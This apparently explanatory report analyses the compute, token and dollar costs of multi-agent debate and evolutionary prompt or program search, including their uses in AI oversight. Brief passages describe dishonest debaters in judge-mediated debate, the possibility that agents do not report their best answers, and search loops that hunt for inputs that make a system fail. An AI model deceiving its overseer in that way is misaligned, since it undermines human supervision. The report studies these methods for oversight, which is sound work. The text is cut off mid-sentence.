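# Computational cost of multi-agent debate and evolutionary search pipelines

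## How debate and evolutionary search work, and what they cost

A model call consists of one prompt to a language model and the response it writes. Most questions that people put to a model take one call, but multi-agent debate and evolutionary search both make many calls on a single problem. In a debate, several instances of a model, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and argue about them. In an evolutionary search, a model repeatedly rewrites the best candidates in a pool (programs, prompts or test cases), and a scoring procedure determines which rewrites stay in the pool.

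Researchers mostly use the two methods to get better answers out of a model. Debate also has an older use as a proposal for scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker or busier overseer supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check directly. Evolutionary search can also help with oversight, by improving an automated judge's instructions or finding inputs that make a system fail. Whether these uses can become routine depends a good deal on how much compute they need, and understanding that requires knowing how each method works.

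### Debate among equals

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a simple debate procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer. A debate round is one pass in which every agent responds once, and the exchange repeats for as many rounds as the experimenter's budget allows.

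In one example of multi-agent debate, two agents solve a school math problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. In the first round, one agent made an algebra mistake and answered 225, while the other answered 595. In the second round, after reading the other agent's response, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It accepted 595 in the third round. The debate took six model calls, although one agent had found the correct answer on its first call.

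Agents do not always converge, so a debate needs a rule for ending. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) found three common rules: a majority vote, a judge's verdict, or consensus. Almost every system he reviewed also stops after a fixed number of rounds. In the design from *When Debate Helps* (2026), each agent sees its own last response and truncated copies of its peers' responses, checks the peers' work and answers again. The final answers go to a vote, and a judge model reads them only if the vote is tied.

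The argument for debate's extra computation is that agents who exchange answers can reach a correct one that none of them started with, which a vote cannot do. Du and colleagues saw this happen, but they also saw groups settle on a wrong answer and affirm it with confidence. With three agents and two rounds, a size they chose "due to computational expense", a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right through debate, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among three. On grade-school word problems the figures were 85%, 77% and 81%, but the test used only a hundred problems and the error margins were about four points, so debate's lead over voting is not secure there. The vote also took three calls per question while the debate took at least six, and the experiment did not test a vote among six.

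### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, had a different problem in mind. They wanted to train AI systems on human judgments in cases where the human cannot tell whether the system's answer is any good. Their game runs in five steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
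4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each agent does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

In a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one exchange to its end, rather than compare every possible destination. This approach assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in a debate, which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim. They treat it as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

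"AI Safety via Debate" reports a first test that used images instead of language. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, while a weak classifier, acting as the judge, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

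Results from one kind of debate mostly don't carry over to the other. In answer-improving debate, the kind that Du and colleagues study, the agents are equals with no judge, and success is measured by how often the group's answer is right. In judge-mediated debate, success is measured by whether a judge who knows less than the debaters reaches the right verdict more often with their help than without it. If voting turned out to match answer-improving debate with less compute, that would weaken the case for using debate to raise a model's exam scores. It would have little bearing on judge-mediated debate, because voting assumes that each agent reports its best answer, and an overseer may have reason to doubt that. Nor does the jump in the pixel game carry over to answer-improving debate, because it came from debaters who could see what the judge could not, and three copies of one model reading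 the same question have no such advantage over each other.

### An evolutionary loop

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example of evolutionary search. One of its tasks is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, here 30 or 60. Each candidate is an order in which to visit the cities. The search starts with a population of valid routes, and a short program measures each route's length and gives shorter routes higher fitness scores. The search then picks parents from the top fifth of the population, favouring the fittest, and prompts the model with them to generate new routes. The program scores the new routes, removes duplicates, adds the rest to the population and trims it back to size. This completes one generation, and the next starts from the updated population.

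Each search in this study ran for 30 generations of ten proposals, with one call per proposal, so a search made 300 calls. With 15 models, eight tasks and two repeats, the total was about 72,000 calls, which Zhang and colleagues estimate cost them around $500, or roughly two dollars a search. These methods are therefore not always expensive, though the models here were mostly small or old and the proposals were short.

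Current pipelines descend from three Google DeepMind systems. FunSearch (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*) paired a fast model with an automatic evaluator and found new mathematical constructions after about a million samples. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves prompts instead of programs, along with the instructions for rewriting those prompts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) evolves whole code files with stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* documents the system for users who supply their own starting code and evaluation metrics, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) offers an open-source counterpart.

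### What to count

Counting calls is the easiest but least precise way to measure cost, since a call may involve a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. A token is the unit of text, a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Most providers charge by the token, with a higher rate for output than for input. Agents in a debate reread each other's answers every round, so their input grows as the debate goes on. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents with nine separate answers from the same small model. Both methods made nine calls and produced nearly the same amount of text (the ratio was 1.06), but the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens when input was counted too.

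The cost of a run also depends on the price per token, which varies widely between models. When Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on one fairly easy inequality, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. But the expensive model cost about 15 times more per input token and 30 times more per output token, so the cheap model was much cheaper overall, and it beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

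A faster run can cost more money. Georgiev and colleagues found that 20 parallel threads reached a good result much sooner than two did, but made more calls in total. Some waiting is unavoidable, because a debater cannot answer its peers before they have spoken, and a new generation cannot start until its parents have been scored. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the debate took 1.6 times as long as the nine separate answers.

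Evolutionary search has to evaluate candidates, a step that a debate among equals lacks. Evaluation can take very little computation, as with adding up the length of a route, or it can account for most of the computation in the search. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single new program. When every evaluation gets the same fixed time, as in the work of Georgiev and colleagues, processor hours rise in proportion to model calls. Sometimes the evaluation itself consists of model calls. Promptbreeder scores a candidate by trying it on 100 questions. Since a candidate usually contains two prompts applied one after the other, scoring it usually takes 200 calls, although writing it may have taken only one.

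These pipelines also take human time, which published accounts of cost tend to leave out. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a new problem usually takes up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the same system, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. Both can be true because a well-posed inequality comes with its own score, unlike an open-ended scientific goal. Most goals in oversight are more like the scientific goal. In judge-mediated debate, humans give the verdicts, and Irving and colleagues concede that there may not be enough human time to judge every debate. They propose training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates.

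### The rival for the same money

An alternative to a nine-call debate is independent sampling, which uses the nine calls to ask the same question nine times. The responses do not see each other, and the final answer is the majority answer or, where a score is available, the best-scoring response. The majority version is called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). In that paper's experiments, which used between one and 40 samples, accuracy kept rising with the number of samples.

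If a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, and a majority of nine with probability 0.73. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right with probability 0.27, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. With many possible answers, the right one can still win the vote when the model gives it only three times in ten, if the mistakes are spread over many different wrong answers, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The same book reports that Google's PaLM model scored 56.5% on the grade-school problems with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote of 40, and it puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 samples.

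Independent sampling is the natural baseline for an answer-improving debate because the debate's first round is already independent sampling. The later rounds are justified only if they improve the answer more than spending the same money on further samples, which require no rereading of earlier answers and can all run at once. For evolutionary search, the baseline draws as many candidates as the search would, all from the starting prompt, scores them the same way and keeps the best.

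An equal-budget comparison tests this by giving both methods the same budget, but the result can depend on whether that budget counts calls, generated tokens or total tokens. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* found that debate's advantage over a single answer disappeared when it was compared with nine samples. The two methods used equal numbers of calls and generated tokens, and debate used more total tokens. The choice of competing method matters just as much, because the same experiment can show debate winning against one method and losing to another at equal budget. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), with generated tokens held equal, voting did at least as well as debate, but debate beat a single agent that used its whole budget on one long chain of reasoning.

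### Four uses in oversight

The most direct use of debate is to judge an AI system's outputs. Debaters argue over each answer the system gives, or each one that looks suspicious, and a judge rules on it. Every debate uses more compute, so ten times the traffic requires ten times the compute.

Debate can also supply rewards for training, as Irving and colleagues intended. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, and once trained they can answer users without holding a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal reason to hope that such training favours honesty. It shows that where a suitable debate protocol exists, the side arguing for the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training language models to debate through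 self-play made judges more accurate. This approach adds computation to training, which already requires a lot of it.

Evolutionary search can improve a judge's prompt. Fernando and colleagues evolved a prompt for detecting hate speech that scored 89% on a standard dataset, compared with 80% for a plain hand-written instruction. The search is paid for only once, so if it cost $500 and the prompt was then used for a million judgments, it would add 0.05 cents to each, plus the extra cost of processing the longer prompt.

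The same evolutionary loop can be used to find failures. The population is then a set of test inputs, and an input's fitness score is higher the worse the system under test behaves on it. The search has to be repeated for each new version of the system, and part of the compute goes to running the system on every input tried. The search also needs a scorer that recognises bad behaviour, which the overseer may not have.

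An amount of compute that is prohibitive for checking every output could therefore be minor in a training run, or in a search run once per release. Do debate and evolutionary search take too much compute for any of these uses, and if so, which ones?

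## Counting model calls from the algorithms

The experimenter's choice of settings determines most of the computation a debate or search requires. For a debate, these settings are the number of agents and rounds; for a search, they are the population size and number of generations. Readers can therefore calculate the number of model calls from the published procedure without running anything, and see which setting to reduce if the total is too high.

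### Debates

In the debate that Du and colleagues describe, each agent makes one call per round, counting the independent first answers as round one. A debate with N agents and R rounds therefore takes N × R calls. A judge that reads the finished debate adds one call, and a judge that comments after every round adds R.

One call is enough because each agent responds to all its peers at once. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation from the University of Bath, splits that step up. After the first answers, every agent writes a separate critique of every other agent's answer, and then each agent revises its own answer in light of the critiques it received. With n agents, the critiques take n(n − 1) calls and the revisions take n, which makes n² calls per round. For q questions and r rounds of critique and revision, the total is

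qn + qrn²

where the first term covers the initial answers. For a single question, with first answers and then two rounds of revision, the two designs compare like this:

| Agents | Calls if each agent reads all its peers at once | Calls if each critique is separate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 6 | 18 | 78 |
| 12 | 36 | 300 |

Putting all the answers into one prompt makes the number of calls grow only with the number of agents, N, but input tokens still grow with N² because each agent's prompt contains the other N − 1 answers.

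Pecher uses separate critiques so that the critics are independent and hard on each other. He hides the current round's other comments from each critic and tells it to point out errors rather than say whether it agrees. The separate critiques required enough model calls to affect his experiments. He capped simultaneous requests at 20 with one provider and 10 with another, and he ran smaller experiments with the second because it also limits tokens per day.

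Pecher discusses two ways to make fewer calls. The first puts several questions into each prompt, which replaces q in the formula with the number of batches. When he tried this in a prototype on the university's own machines, the models' output degenerated into noise. The second has each agent hear from only k critics, so a round takes n(k + 1) calls, which is linear in n as long as k stays fixed. Twelve agents with two critics each would then need 84 calls for two rounds instead of 300. He did not test this version because he wanted to find out first whether the full one works.

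### Evolutionary search

For an evolutionary search, the count is

generations × proposals per generation × (calls to write a proposal + calls to score it)

For the travelling salesman searches, the count was 30 × 10 × (1 + 0) = 300 model calls, because scoring a route took none. Scoring a prompt takes many calls because the prompt has to be tried on a set of examples.

In *EvoPrompt*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) evolve prompts for tasks such as sorting film reviews by sentiment. A model creates each new prompt in one call by merging two parent prompts and altering the result. Testing that prompt on a development set, a collection of examples with known answers, takes one call per example. For a population of N prompts, T generations and |D| development examples, they give the total as N × T × (1 + |D|). All their experiments used ten prompts and ten generations. With 200 examples for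 classification, the formula gives 20,100 calls; with 100 for summarising and simplifying text, 10,100; and with 50 for a set of hard reasoning tasks, 5,100.

Only 100 of those calls write prompts. In the classification runs, the other 20,000 (99.5%) score them. The formula leaves out scoring the starting population, which adds another 2,000 calls.

Because scoring takes nearly all the calls, a more elaborate way of writing prompts adds very little to the total. A second version of EvoPrompt has the model compare two prompts, alter only the parts where they differ, combine the result with the best prompt so far and cross that with another prompt, all in one response. On seven classification tasks with a small open model, it averaged 77.05% accuracy, against 76.25% for the simpler version. In a token count on one of those tasks, it used only about 2% more. The choice of scoring model affects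 the bill much more. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts, but each prompt has to be tested on the model that will eventually use it, so nearly all the calls are charged at that model's price.

A smaller development set reduces the number of model calls but makes the scores less reliable. If a prompt's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points on 50 examples and 3.2 points on 200. Halving the error takes four times as many calls, but with too few examples the search can keep a prompt that scored well by chance over a better one.

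Using a smaller population may be a safer way to save calls on easy tasks. Guo and colleagues found that six prompts did about as well as ten at simplifying text, while harder classification tasks benefited from the larger population. They put the overhead of ten prompts at 2.5 times that of six, although their formula gives 1.7 times if nothing else changes. Stopping early also helps. On one sentiment task, the simpler version stopped improving after seven generations, so stopping there would have saved 30% of the calls in a ten-generation run. It needed 15 generations on a task that involved separating subjective from objective sentences.

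Promptbreeder uses even more calls. Fernando and colleagues used a population of 50 and typically ran it for 20 to 30 generations. In each generation, the program forms 25 random pairs and replaces the less fit member of each pair with an altered copy of the other. Scoring a candidate takes about 200 calls, so the 25 new candidates need 5,000 calls per generation. A full run needs 100,000 to 150,000, plus 10,000 for the starting population. If the program also rescores the survivors in every generation, the total rises to 200,000 to 300,000. Writing the candidates accounts for less than 1% of the calls, even though two of the nine ways of altering a prompt take two calls, one to write a new instruction for making changes and one to apply it.

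### A search that holds debates

Both of these systems need questions with known answers, which tasks such as creative writing don't have. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes DEEVO, a search system from Amazon built for such tasks. DEEVO uses debate as the fitness test, so its cost combines the call counts for debate and evolutionary search.

In each generation, DEEVO randomly pairs the prompts in its population. It runs both prompts in a pair on the same randomly chosen input to get two responses. Two debaters argue over several rounds, each defending one response, and a judge model names the winner. In a further call, a model reads the transcript and combines the two prompts into a child, taking more from the winner. One more call edits some of the children.

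The winners and losers exchange rating points under the Elo system, which chess players use. A prompt rated rᵢ has an expected score against a prompt rated rⱼ of

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

and after the match its rating changes by a constant K times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and that expectation. All prompts start at 1000. When two new prompts meet, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains K/2 points and the loser drops K/2. Ratings are plain arithmetic and take no model calls. Neither does choosing the next generation, which reserves some places for new children and fills the rest by rating.

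Nair and colleagues ran the search with ten prompts, five generations, three rounds of debate and a 40% chance of editing each child. In their published code, the debaters each make an opening statement before the three rounds begin. One pair then needs the following calls:

| Step | Calls |
|---|---|
| Two prompts respond to the input | 2 |
| Opening statements | 2 |
| Three rounds of rebuttal by two debaters | 6 |
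| Verdict | 1 |
| Combining the prompts into a child | 1 |
| Editing the child, 40% of the time | 0.4 |
| Total | 12.4 |

Five pairs in each of five generations make 25 debates, which at 12.4 calls per debate is 310 calls. This count comes from the settings and the code, not from a log of requests, and other readings of the method give smaller totals. If the three rounds already include the opening statements, the total is 260. If each round is a single call in which the model argues both sides, it is 185. If there is no debate and a judge only reads the two responses and picks one, it is 110.

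The general formula, for n prompts, G generations, d rounds of rebuttal and an editing probability of m, is

G × (n/2) × (6 + 2d + m)

or 4 + 2d + m in the last bracket if there are no separate opening statements. Nair and colleagues say that the cost is linear in population size, debate depth and number of generations. That is right for each of the three taken alone, but depth has a gentler effect than the other two. Going from three rounds to six raises the calls per pair from 12.4 to 18.4, a factor of about 1.5 (or 1.6 without opening statements), because the responses, the verdict and the child do not have to be produced again. Doubling the population or the generations doubles everything. And the three costs multiply: doubling all of them takes the search from 310 calls to 1,840, or 5.9 times as many. Without opening statements the factor is 6.3, and with very long debates it approaches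 8.

Waiting time depends on how many calls must run in sequence. The pairs can debate at the same time, and the two debaters' calls in each round can also run together because, in the published code, both respond to the same history. A generation then takes at most eight sequential steps, and the whole search at most 40. Enlarging the population adds calls but hardly any waiting if the provider allows enough simultaneous requests, while each extra round of debate adds a step to every generation.

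DEEVO makes far fewer calls than EvoPrompt (310 against 20,100) because it compares each pair of prompts on only one input. That comparison takes 11 calls: two responses, eight debate turns and a verdict. EvoPrompt would need only two, one for each prompt, because it can check the responses against known answers. If DEEVO held a debate on each of 200 inputs, as many as EvoPrompt uses for classification, its 25 pairings would take 55,000 calls.

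### How many opponents each prompt meets

One match per generation provides little evidence of a prompt's quality. An initial prompt that survives to the end has played five matches, and a prompt created in the last generation has played none. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that Elo needs many matches to rate a newcomer accurately, so they reserve places for new prompts. They also compared the ratings with the accuracy of the final prompts' predictions and found correlations of 0.137 for the average rating and 0.156 for the highest. Both are statistically significant, but even the larger one explains only about 2.4% of the variation.

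More matches would give better ratings. How much they cost depends on how the program chooses opponents:

| Pairing | Matches for n prompts | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | n/2 | 5 | 10 |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 9 | 19 |
| Four opponents each | 2n | 20 | 40 |
| Every prompt meets every other | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 190 |

If every prompt was paired with every other and each match followed the same steps as before, a five-generation search with 10 prompts would take 2,790 calls instead of 310. With 20 prompts, it would take 11,780. The cost would grow roughly quadratically with population size, like the cost of full critique among debaters, instead of linearly.

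Some of those calls are easy to avoid. The search would need only 2,110 calls if all ten prompts responded to the same input once and the program continued to create only five children per generation. The total would still grow quadratically with the number of prompts, because debates make up nearly all of the remaining calls. Giving each prompt a fixed number of opponents keeps the growth linear, and four opponents would provide four times as much evidence as random pairs do. A knockout takes even fewer calls, but it is better at finding a single winner than at ranking the rest, and an evolutionary search needs a decent ranking to decide which prompts survive.

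### What DEEVO's debates bought

Nair and colleagues tested how much the debates contribute by replacing them with a single judge call. They used ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations at a clothing retailer in which the model has to help staff within the shop's rules. The search with debate produced a prompt that scored 83.7%, while the search with a single judge produced one that scored 74.1%. This was slightly below the 74.5% they got by asking the model to reason step by step, without any search.

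The 9.6-point gain is large, but the two versions had unequal budgets. If the other settings stayed the same, the version with debate made 310 calls, 2.8 times the 110 made by the single-judge version. With the same budget, the single-judge version could have taken a majority over nine verdicts per pair instead of relying on one (exactly 310 calls), compared each pair on three or four inputs, or run for 14 generations. Using more inputs seems the most promising option, because one input reveals little about a prompt. Any of these changes might have closed some or all of the gap, but the experiment did not test them. Matching the number of calls would still favour debate somewhat, because later debate turns have longer prompts than a simple verdict does.

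Some other results are more favourable to debate. When Nair and colleagues ran the whole search, including the debates, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of the main experiment, the resulting prompt scored 76.5%, slightly better than the prompt produced using single verdicts on the larger model. Someone deciding how to spend money might therefore reasonably choose more calls over a stronger model. On open-ended tasks in writing, roleplay and the humanities, prompts from the full system beat prompts from the single-judge version in 82% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model and the category. However, a single-pass model judge also picked those winners, with the order of the outputs swapped in half the trials to limit bias, so these comparisons are weak evidence if single verdicts are too unreliable to guide the search.

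The benefit of debate also depends on the task. SPO, a rival method in which a model compares outputs without a debate, scored 77.3% on ABCD, well behind DEEVO. On the simpler task of working out whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, SPO scored 97.2% and DEEVO 97.0%. The model scored 91.3% on this task without any optimised prompt, which left little room for debate to improve the result.

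A large number of calls does not guarantee a good prompt either. Promptbreeder, at its published settings, makes hundreds of times as many calls as DEEVO, but it scored only 49.1% on ABCD in the same comparison, while a plain prompt scored 68.5%. A result so far below the starting point suggests that something went wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare if both worked as intended.

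Nair and colleagues list cost first among DEEVO's limitations. They warn that it can become prohibitive in production, particularly for complex multi-agent systems that need powerful models and frequent optimisation. They also say that the search lacks a good stopping rule, so it can keep running for marginal improvements, and that a model judging without human input may develop criteria that drift from what the organisation wants. More calls would not fix this drift, and a longer search could make it worse by adapting the prompts further to the judge's criteria.

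The DEEVO paper nevertheless concludes that the expense is "insignificant" compared with the cost of developing and keeping human expertise in prompt engineering. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for a single search. If a call cost five cents, 310 calls would cost $15.50, less than many engineers earn in an hour. The argument is weaker if an organisation has hundreds of prompts and optimises them again whenever a model or a policy changes, which is the situation the paper itself warns about. The paper also compares DEEVO with the wrong alternative, because someone who has already decided to automate the work is choosing between debate and a cheaper automatic test, both of which save about the same amount of human labour.

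### When the calls are the small part

Model calls account for all of DEEVO's computation, but *Debate2Create* (2026) describes a system in which they are a minor part. The system uses two agents to design simulated robots. One proposes body shapes, and the other criticises them and writes a reward function, the formula that determines which movements a learning algorithm encourages. A physics simulator then trains a controller for each combination of body and reward, and measures how far the robot travels.

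The budget for one round of this debate is 36 requests to the model:

| Step | Requests |
|---|---|
| Propose four bodies | 4 |
| Criticise them | 4 |
| Revise the four bodies | 4 |
| Criticise the revised bodies | 4 |
| Write four reward functions for each body | 16 |
| Comment on the best result from four points of view | 4 |

As with DEEVO, this count is calculated from the settings and assumes one request per sample. The true number is probably a little higher, because about 3% of the reward functions fail to compile at the first attempt and the system sends another request to repair them. Only the token figures, about 140,000 input tokens and 35,000 output tokens per round, come from logged runs.

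A complete run has five rounds and makes 180 requests. It also trains 16 combinations in every round, for a total of 80 training runs. Each combination takes about half an hour of GPU time, so a complete run needs about 40 GPU-hours. The experiments covered five robots with three searches each, for a total of 2,700 requests and 600 GPU-hours before the final tests. *Debate2Create* names training, not model requests, as the main limit on using the method for larger problems.

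Training runs also increase faster than requests. For b bodies and f reward functions per body, a round takes 4b + bf + 4 requests and bf training runs. Doubling both b and f from four to eight raises the requests from 36 to 100, a factor of 2.8, and the training runs from 16 to 64, a factor of four. The debate therefore accounts for a smaller share of the total computation as the search grows.

When each test is this expensive, a few extra model calls to improve a proposal first can easily be worth the money. In each round, the second agent checks the first four bodies for control problems, and only the revised versions go to the simulator for training. The full system's best designs scored 18% to 35% higher than those of a baseline that generated 80 candidates with no feedback between them. Both trained the same number of candidates, so the comparison is close to equal in training, which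 accounts for most of the cost, but not in model calls. The comparison used only three searches per robot, and the feedback included simulator results from earlier rounds as well as the agents' criticism, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the debate. Two other versions help to separate these effects, and both did worse than the full system. One kept the rounds of feedback but had a single agent do both jobs, and the other trained the first proposals without revising them.

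Here too, a cheaper model may make the whole search more expensive. On a four-legged robot, the final scores from three sizes of GPT-5 did not differ significantly, but 49.2% of the mini version's candidates failed almost completely in the simulator, compared with 15.8% of those from the full-size GPT-5.2. In a search of 80 training runs, that is about 39 failures against 13, or roughly 20 wasted GPU-hours against six. The savings from the smaller model's cheaper requests would have to cover about 14 extra GPU-hours per search.

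## Why tokens grow faster than calls

The last call of a debate uses more tokens than the first because its prompt also contains what the agents have already written, so counting calls alone misses this growth. Tokens per call can also grow in evolutionary searches if their prompts accumulate past candidates, but debate depends on agents rereading earlier responses.

### Two ways to build the prompt

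Suppose N agents debate for R rounds, the question has q tokens, and every answer has L tokens. Each of the N × R calls takes the question as input once and outputs one answer, so the debate uses NRq input tokens for the question and NRL output tokens for the answers, regardless of what else the agents read.

The cheaper design shows each agent only the answers from the previous round, including its own. Each prompt after the first round then contains N answers, and N agents read them, so the total input is

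NRq + N²L(R − 1)

Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, but use the actual length of each answer instead of an average.

The other design shows every agent the whole debate so far. A prompt in round two contains one round of answers, a prompt in round three contains two, and so on up to R − 1. The total input is then

NRq + N²L × R(R − 1)/2

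If three agents debate a 100-token question for three rounds and each answer is 300 tokens long, they make nine calls and write 2,700 tokens. Reading the question in every call adds 900 tokens. Reading earlier answers adds 5,400 if the agents see only the previous round, for a total of 9,000, or 8,100 if they see the whole history, for a total of 11,700. Nine independent samples also write 2,700 tokens but read only the question, for a total of 3,600. The debate with full history therefore uses 3.25 times as many tokens as sampling for the same number of calls, close to the 3.4 times that *Beyond Symmetric Agents* measured.

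Larger debates widen the gap:

| Debate | Calls | Tokens, last round only | Tokens, full history | Tokens, same number of independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 3 rounds | 9 | 9,000 | 11,700 | 3,600 |
| 6 agents, 3 rounds | 18 | 28,800 | 39,600 | 7,200 |
| 3 agents, 6 rounds | 18 | 20,700 | 47,700 | 7,200 |
| 6 agents, 6 rounds | 36 | 68,400 | 176,400 | 14,400 |

Going from three agents to six doubles the calls but multiplies the tokens by 3.4 when agents read the full history. Doubling the rounds instead multiplies the tokens by 4.1 with full history, but by only 2.3 if agents read just the last round. Dropping older rounds therefore reduces token use more effectively in debates with many rounds than in debates with many agents.

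### What logged debates used

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, ran three agents for five rounds on grade-school math problems, with the full history in every prompt. They report about 59,500 input tokens per problem (59,200 in their results table). The formula gives that total if an average answer has about 650 tokens, which means the agents read roughly six tokens for every one they wrote. At that answer length, the debate used about 69,000 tokens per problem, input and output together, compared with about 10,500 for fifteen independent samples.

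The longest single prompt contains 12 earlier answers, or about 7,800 tokens, which fits within the context window (the limit on how much text a model can take in at once) of many current models. Wu and colleagues say that the total exceeds typical context windows, but that total is spread over 15 calls. Most users will run into cost problems long before they reach the context limit.

The last-round formula also roughly matches measured token use. Tian and colleagues compared six independent samples with a two-round debate among three agents. For 100-token questions and 300-token answers, the formula predicts that sampling will use 47% as many tokens as the debate. In most of their tests, sampling used between 43% and 53% as many.

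### A price per question

When the question itself is long, rereading matters much less. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The passages take up about 2,000 tokens, and every call has to read them. In the debate, two agents each give an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator decides, for a total of seven calls. Amazon's hosting service charged 22 cents per million tokens in March 2026, for input and output alike, which gives these costs:

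| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per question | Cost per day for 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 2,000 | 9 | $0.00044 | $4.42 |
| Vote among three | 3 | 6,000 | 26 | $0.00133 | $13.26 |
| Debate | 7 | 14,000 | 518 | $0.00319 | $31.94 |

The debate makes 2.3 times as many calls as the vote and costs 2.4 times as much, so the number of calls predicts cost well here. The input figures are estimates (seven calls of 2,000 tokens each for the debate) and exclude the arguments agents read from each other. Including those arguments would raise the debate's cost by less than a fifth, even if each of the five later calls included as input all 518 tokens that the median debate produced.

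Hu and colleagues also price a mixed policy, which takes a vote among three answers first and holds a debate only if all three differ. They estimate $16.19 a day, assuming about 3.6 calls per question. That looks too low, because all three answers differed on about a quarter of the questions. Three calls for the vote, plus a seven-call debate a quarter of the time, average 4.75 calls per question, or about $21 a day. This would still be a third cheaper than debating every question.

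Oversight often involves a longer input than a short math problem does, because the material under review may be a long document or a record of an agent's work. Suppose three agents debate a 20,000-token document for three rounds, each writing 300 tokens per round and rereading the document and all earlier messages each time. The debate uses 190,800 tokens, only 4% more than the 182,700 used by nine independent reviews of the same length. Nearly all the tokens in both cases come from reading the document nine times.

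The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of method. *Prompt caching*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in autumn 2026. At those prices, the debate that cost Hu and colleagues a third of a cent would cost about 6.6 cents, or $664 a day for 10,000 questions, assuming the larger model wrote as briefly.

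### Output costs more, and some of it is hidden

Llama's equal prices for input and output are unusual. For Opus 5.5, output costs five times as much as input. The extra tokens that a debate uses over sampling are all input, so at such prices the cost grows by less than the token count. The nine-call debate with full history uses 3.25 times as many tokens as nine samples but costs 1.6 times as much, at 9 cents compared with 5.8 cents.

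Reasoning models narrow the cost gap further. They write a long train of thought before the visible answer, and providers bill it as output even if the user never sees it. Suppose each agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its 300-token answer, and the other agents read only the answer. The debate then costs 45 cents and nine samples cost 42 cents. Both cost several times as much as before, but the difference between them has shrunk to 8%.

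That holds only if the reasoning stays out of later prompts. If agents also read each other's reasoning, every answer is in effect 2,300 tokens long, and the debate costs 67 cents. Tian and colleagues had this problem with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and passed on only the first 4,096 tokens of each agent's output. On one set of hard competition problems, six samples from this model used 85% as many tokens as the debate, instead of about half. Rereading an agent's own reasoning may also add to the cost. Anthropic's recent models keep earlier reasoning in a continuing conversation by default, and it counts as input when the model rereads it. A program that builds a fresh prompt for each round avoids that charge.

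### Caching the shared text

Much of the input in a debate repeats text the models have already processed. Prompt caching lets a provider store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt begins the same way. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most of its models and a twentieth on Opus 5.5. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the input price to store text and a tenth to read it back on its GPT-5.6 generation, and Google takes 90% off cached tokens on recent Gemini models.

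A debate gets these discounts only if the programmer arranges it to fit the rules of the cache:

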